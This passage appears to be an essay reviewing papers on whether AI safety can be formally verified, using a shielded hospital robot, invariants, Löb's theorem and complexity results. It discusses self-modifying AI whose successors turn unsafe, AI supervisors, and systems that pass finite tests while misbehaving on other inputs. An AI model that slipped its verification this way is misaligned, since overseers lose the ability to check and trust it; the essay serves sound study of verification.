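Undecidability rules out a single method for all programs but still allows proofs about particular ones, just as mathematicians prove theorems without a general method for finding proofs. Kang and Kim call the opposite view a misreading. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, similarly replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on safety.

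The usual tool for such a proof is an invariant, like the one in the hospital's collision proof. The hospital's shield, for example, must never allow a sixth short trip in a shift. It has a counter, c, which starts at 0. If c is below 5 when the robot requests a short trip, the shield adds 1 to c and allows the trip. Otherwise it sends the robot the long way.

Let s be the number of short trips so far. The proof needs the invariant "c equals s, and both are at most 5". The weaker property "s is at most 5" is not enough, because it also holds when s is 5 and c is 0, and in that state the shield would allow a sixth trip.

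- **At the start** c and s are both 0.
- **A short trip** raises both by 1, and happens only if c is below 5.
- **A long trip** changes neither.

The property therefore holds after any number of trips, and it rules out a sixth short trip. The proof also shows where the design is fragile. If the shield's software can restart mid-shift and set c back to 0, the restart breaks "c equals s", and the proof fails until the engineers fix the design.

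The shield also works for robots whose own software nobody can prove safe. We can adapt a program described by Pérez-Acle to make such a robot. It checks each even number above 2 in turn and breaks the rule if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Proving this robot safe without the shield would require proving Goldbach's conjecture. With the shield, its requests for short trips are as harmless as any other robot's.

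Engineers can choose designs for which they can find a proof and reject the rest, including some that are safe. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's core, already works this way. Any checker that never approves an unsafe program has to reject some safe ones. One example is the program "if this checker certifies me, break the rule; otherwise do nothing". The checker can't certify it, because the program would then break the rule. The program therefore does nothing and is safe, but rejecting it loses little.

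Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should build a system so that its safety is proved before anyone deploys it. Developers of large language models don't work this way. A model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its texts has only finitely many possible inputs, so undecidability isn't the obstacle, but there are far too many inputs to check.

### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI models. They propose building AI systems from operations with known proofs, in an architecture that guarantees halting. The journal version (2025) has a more optimistic title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

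However, halting alone is not enough, and the inputs have to be limited too. Suppose that on request number n, the robot runs some program M for n steps, enters the operating theatre if M has finished by then, and otherwise delivers the medicine. This software finishes every request, but it is safe if and only if M runs forever. Pérez-Acle, Melo and colleagues study systems with inputs of fixed length, so in principle one could run the system on every input and check the results. For an input of 1,000 bits, that would take about 10^301 runs.

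Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this works only for one finite system at a time, while an AI that improves itself needs a guarantee for whatever finite system it becomes next. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. But this is again a limit on a method for all statements, and a particular statement can still have a proof that covers every finite structure. For example, the shield's invariant holds for hospitals with any number of corridors.

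Gumbau Mezquita also derives a trilemma: no verifier for general AI systems can be sound, complete (approving every safe system) and tractable (working in a reasonable time) at once. This is a fair summary of the choice, and the hospital should clearly give up completeness, because it can live with rejecting some safe robots.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

His more ambitious argument concerns AI that modifies its own code. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. He assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, as does its next version. He then proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next version will have the same status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

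From this he infers that even if we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be. His own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification removes the answers for all inputs except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem holds in this example only because no algorithm can decide in general whether the present version is safe, but he assumes we already know it is.

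A weaker claim is true, which is that nobody has a general method for predicting whether a safe robot's successor will also be safe. For example, the robot might carry an arbitrary program M that it never runs, while its successor will run M and enter the operating theatre if M finishes. But the hospital can restrict the changes, either by requiring a proof for each new version or by letting the robot rewrite its planning software but not the shield. The invariant then covers every later version. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting the modifications avoids his theorem, but says it sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. He also holds that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. The shielded robot is a counterexample, since it can keep learning new routes and tasks without ever making a sixth short trip.

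Another of his theorems is a useful warning about tests. If a checker looks only at a system's responses to a finite set of inputs, and passes any system that gets those right, some system will pass at every stage of its development while misbehaving on other inputs. He claims that any verifier that finishes must have this limit, but this overlooks verifiers that read the program's code. The shield's proof, for example, is a few lines long and covers every possible sequence of requests.

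He also argues that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor has to be as general as the AI it supervises. That may be true if the supervisor has to work out for itself whether an AI is safe, but a supervisor that only checks proofs doesn't need to be that general and can be a small program that never modifies itself.

### Behaviour too complex to certify

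Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, takes a different approach. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In Hasan's setting, x records one interaction: the input, what the AI did and the policy it should follow. He proves that for any sound formal theory and every large enough n, the theory can't prove any statement of the form

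"x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n".

Suppose the theory could prove K(x) > n for some x. A program could then search through all the theory's proofs until it found one of this form, and print x. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log n bits. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin found the same limit on proofs about complexity in 1974.

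Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. But the unprovable part of the statement is its second half, "K(x) > n", and the theory may still easily prove the first half. For example, a log of a million trips might have such irregular times and destinations that no program much shorter than the log could print it. Anyone could still count the short trips in each shift, and the count would prove that the robot complied. More generally, whenever a finite calculation can settle whether a record complies, every compliant record has a proof of compliance, however complex the record is.

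The paper recommends that AI systems supply a separate proof with each output. This is good advice, but it couldn't work for complex outputs if the paper's conclusion were right.

### Accurate, trusted and as capable as a person

The argument in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) depends on three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
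- A group of people *trusts* the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. An earlier version of the paper used "safe" and "AGI" instead of "accurate" and "human-level reasoning", which made the result sound more alarming.

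In the simplest case, the AI answers every question and always gives the same answer to the same question. We write a program G that sends the AI the question "Will G stop?" G then runs forever if the AI answers "yes" and stops at once otherwise. An accurate AI can't answer "yes", because G would then run forever. G therefore stops, and people who trust the AI can use this argument to solve a problem that the AI can't.

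The proof is correct, but the definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that people fail it too. Suppose a program runs forever if Ann ever certifies that it will stop, and otherwise stops after a week. Ben, who trusts Ann never to be wrong, can conclude that it will stop. Ann can't certify this without making a mistake. Under the definition, this one puzzle about herself would keep her from counting as a human-level reasoner.

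Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result concerns the worst case, that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior. The theorem also does not address harm. An accurate system may cause harm by truthfully telling a poisoner which dose is fatal, and a hospital robot can be safe even if it can't solve puzzles about its own verdicts.

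### An agent that has to trust its successor

Self-reference is a more serious problem for an AI that designs its own replacement. Suppose a robot acts only when it has proved, in some theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The robot can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it would like to rely on the general principle that if T proves an action is safe, the action is safe.

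In 1955 Martin Hugo Löb proved a theorem that stands in the way. Write □φ for "T proves φ". *Löb's theorem*, as Pentera (2026), a security company, states it in a paper on the limits of self-validation, is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So the robot can prove "if T proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. It therefore can't justify the general principle that any action T proves safe is safe, although this principle seems obvious.

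The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove φ, which is equivalent to T together with "not φ" being consistent. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

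Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle for self-modifying AI in 2013 and found ways around part of it. In the simplest, each successor reasons in a slightly weaker theory. T₁ is a base theory T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, but the tenth successor uses T₀ and has no weaker theory in the sequence to pass on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered infinite descending chains of theories, which never run out. They regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

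Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that too much trust causes a different fault. A robot that has to press a button at some point can leave it alone if it fully trusts its successor to make sure the button gets pressed. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, so no robot ever presses the button. The partial solutions they discussed limit how far each agent may trust the next. A deadline also helps, because the last robot before the deadline can't leave the task to a successor.

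Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, notes that technical problems of this kind mostly don't depend on which actions count as right. Even an AI with perfect values couldn't prove that its own standard of proof is reliable.

This matters less for the hospital than it may seem. Löb's theorem is an obstacle when an agent has to rely on proofs that its successor hasn't yet found. If the successor's code keeps an invariant, the robot can prove that directly, without assuming anything about what T proves. The engineers can also judge T from outside. To trust T's proof that something never happens, they only have to accept that T is consistent. The obstacle would be much more serious for an AI that improved itself for many generations with nobody outside to check it.

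### Undecidable or merely expensive

Real computers have limited memory, and people can limit how long a program runs. Such limits make questions about safety decidable, but answering them can take a great deal of computation. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

With a time limit, a checker can run the program until the time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in every case. A program can run the checker on its own code and do the opposite as soon as it gets an answer, so a checker that answers well before the limit will be wrong about that program. A much faster checker must therefore sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer. Invariants are useful because engineers can look for them in the programs they want to use. The shield's proof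 would not get longer if the limit were five billion trips instead of five.

Many other results about cost are conditional, and one important condition turned out to be false. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Claims that a verification problem takes exponential time have lost their support if they relied on this hypothesis. Results that rest on other grounds still stand:

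| Problem | Known difficulty | What follows now |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a network with ReLU activations | NP-complete | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP |
| Checking the hardest specifications that Gumbau Mezquita considers, on one finite system | PSPACE-hard | No polynomial-time method unless P = PSPACE |
| Finding an effective norm with memory | EXPTIME-complete | No polynomial-time method at all |

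P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. No one knows whether P equals either of the other two.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger claim about the problem in the second row. He writes that if P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no verification method faster than exponential. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. A method whose time grows like 2^√n would be slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. For n = 10,000, it would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. The difference is no longer hypothetical, since 3-SAT has turned out to have a method faster than exponential.

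All three rows also describe the worst case. The best tools in the 2026 verification competition still settled most of the problems they were given.
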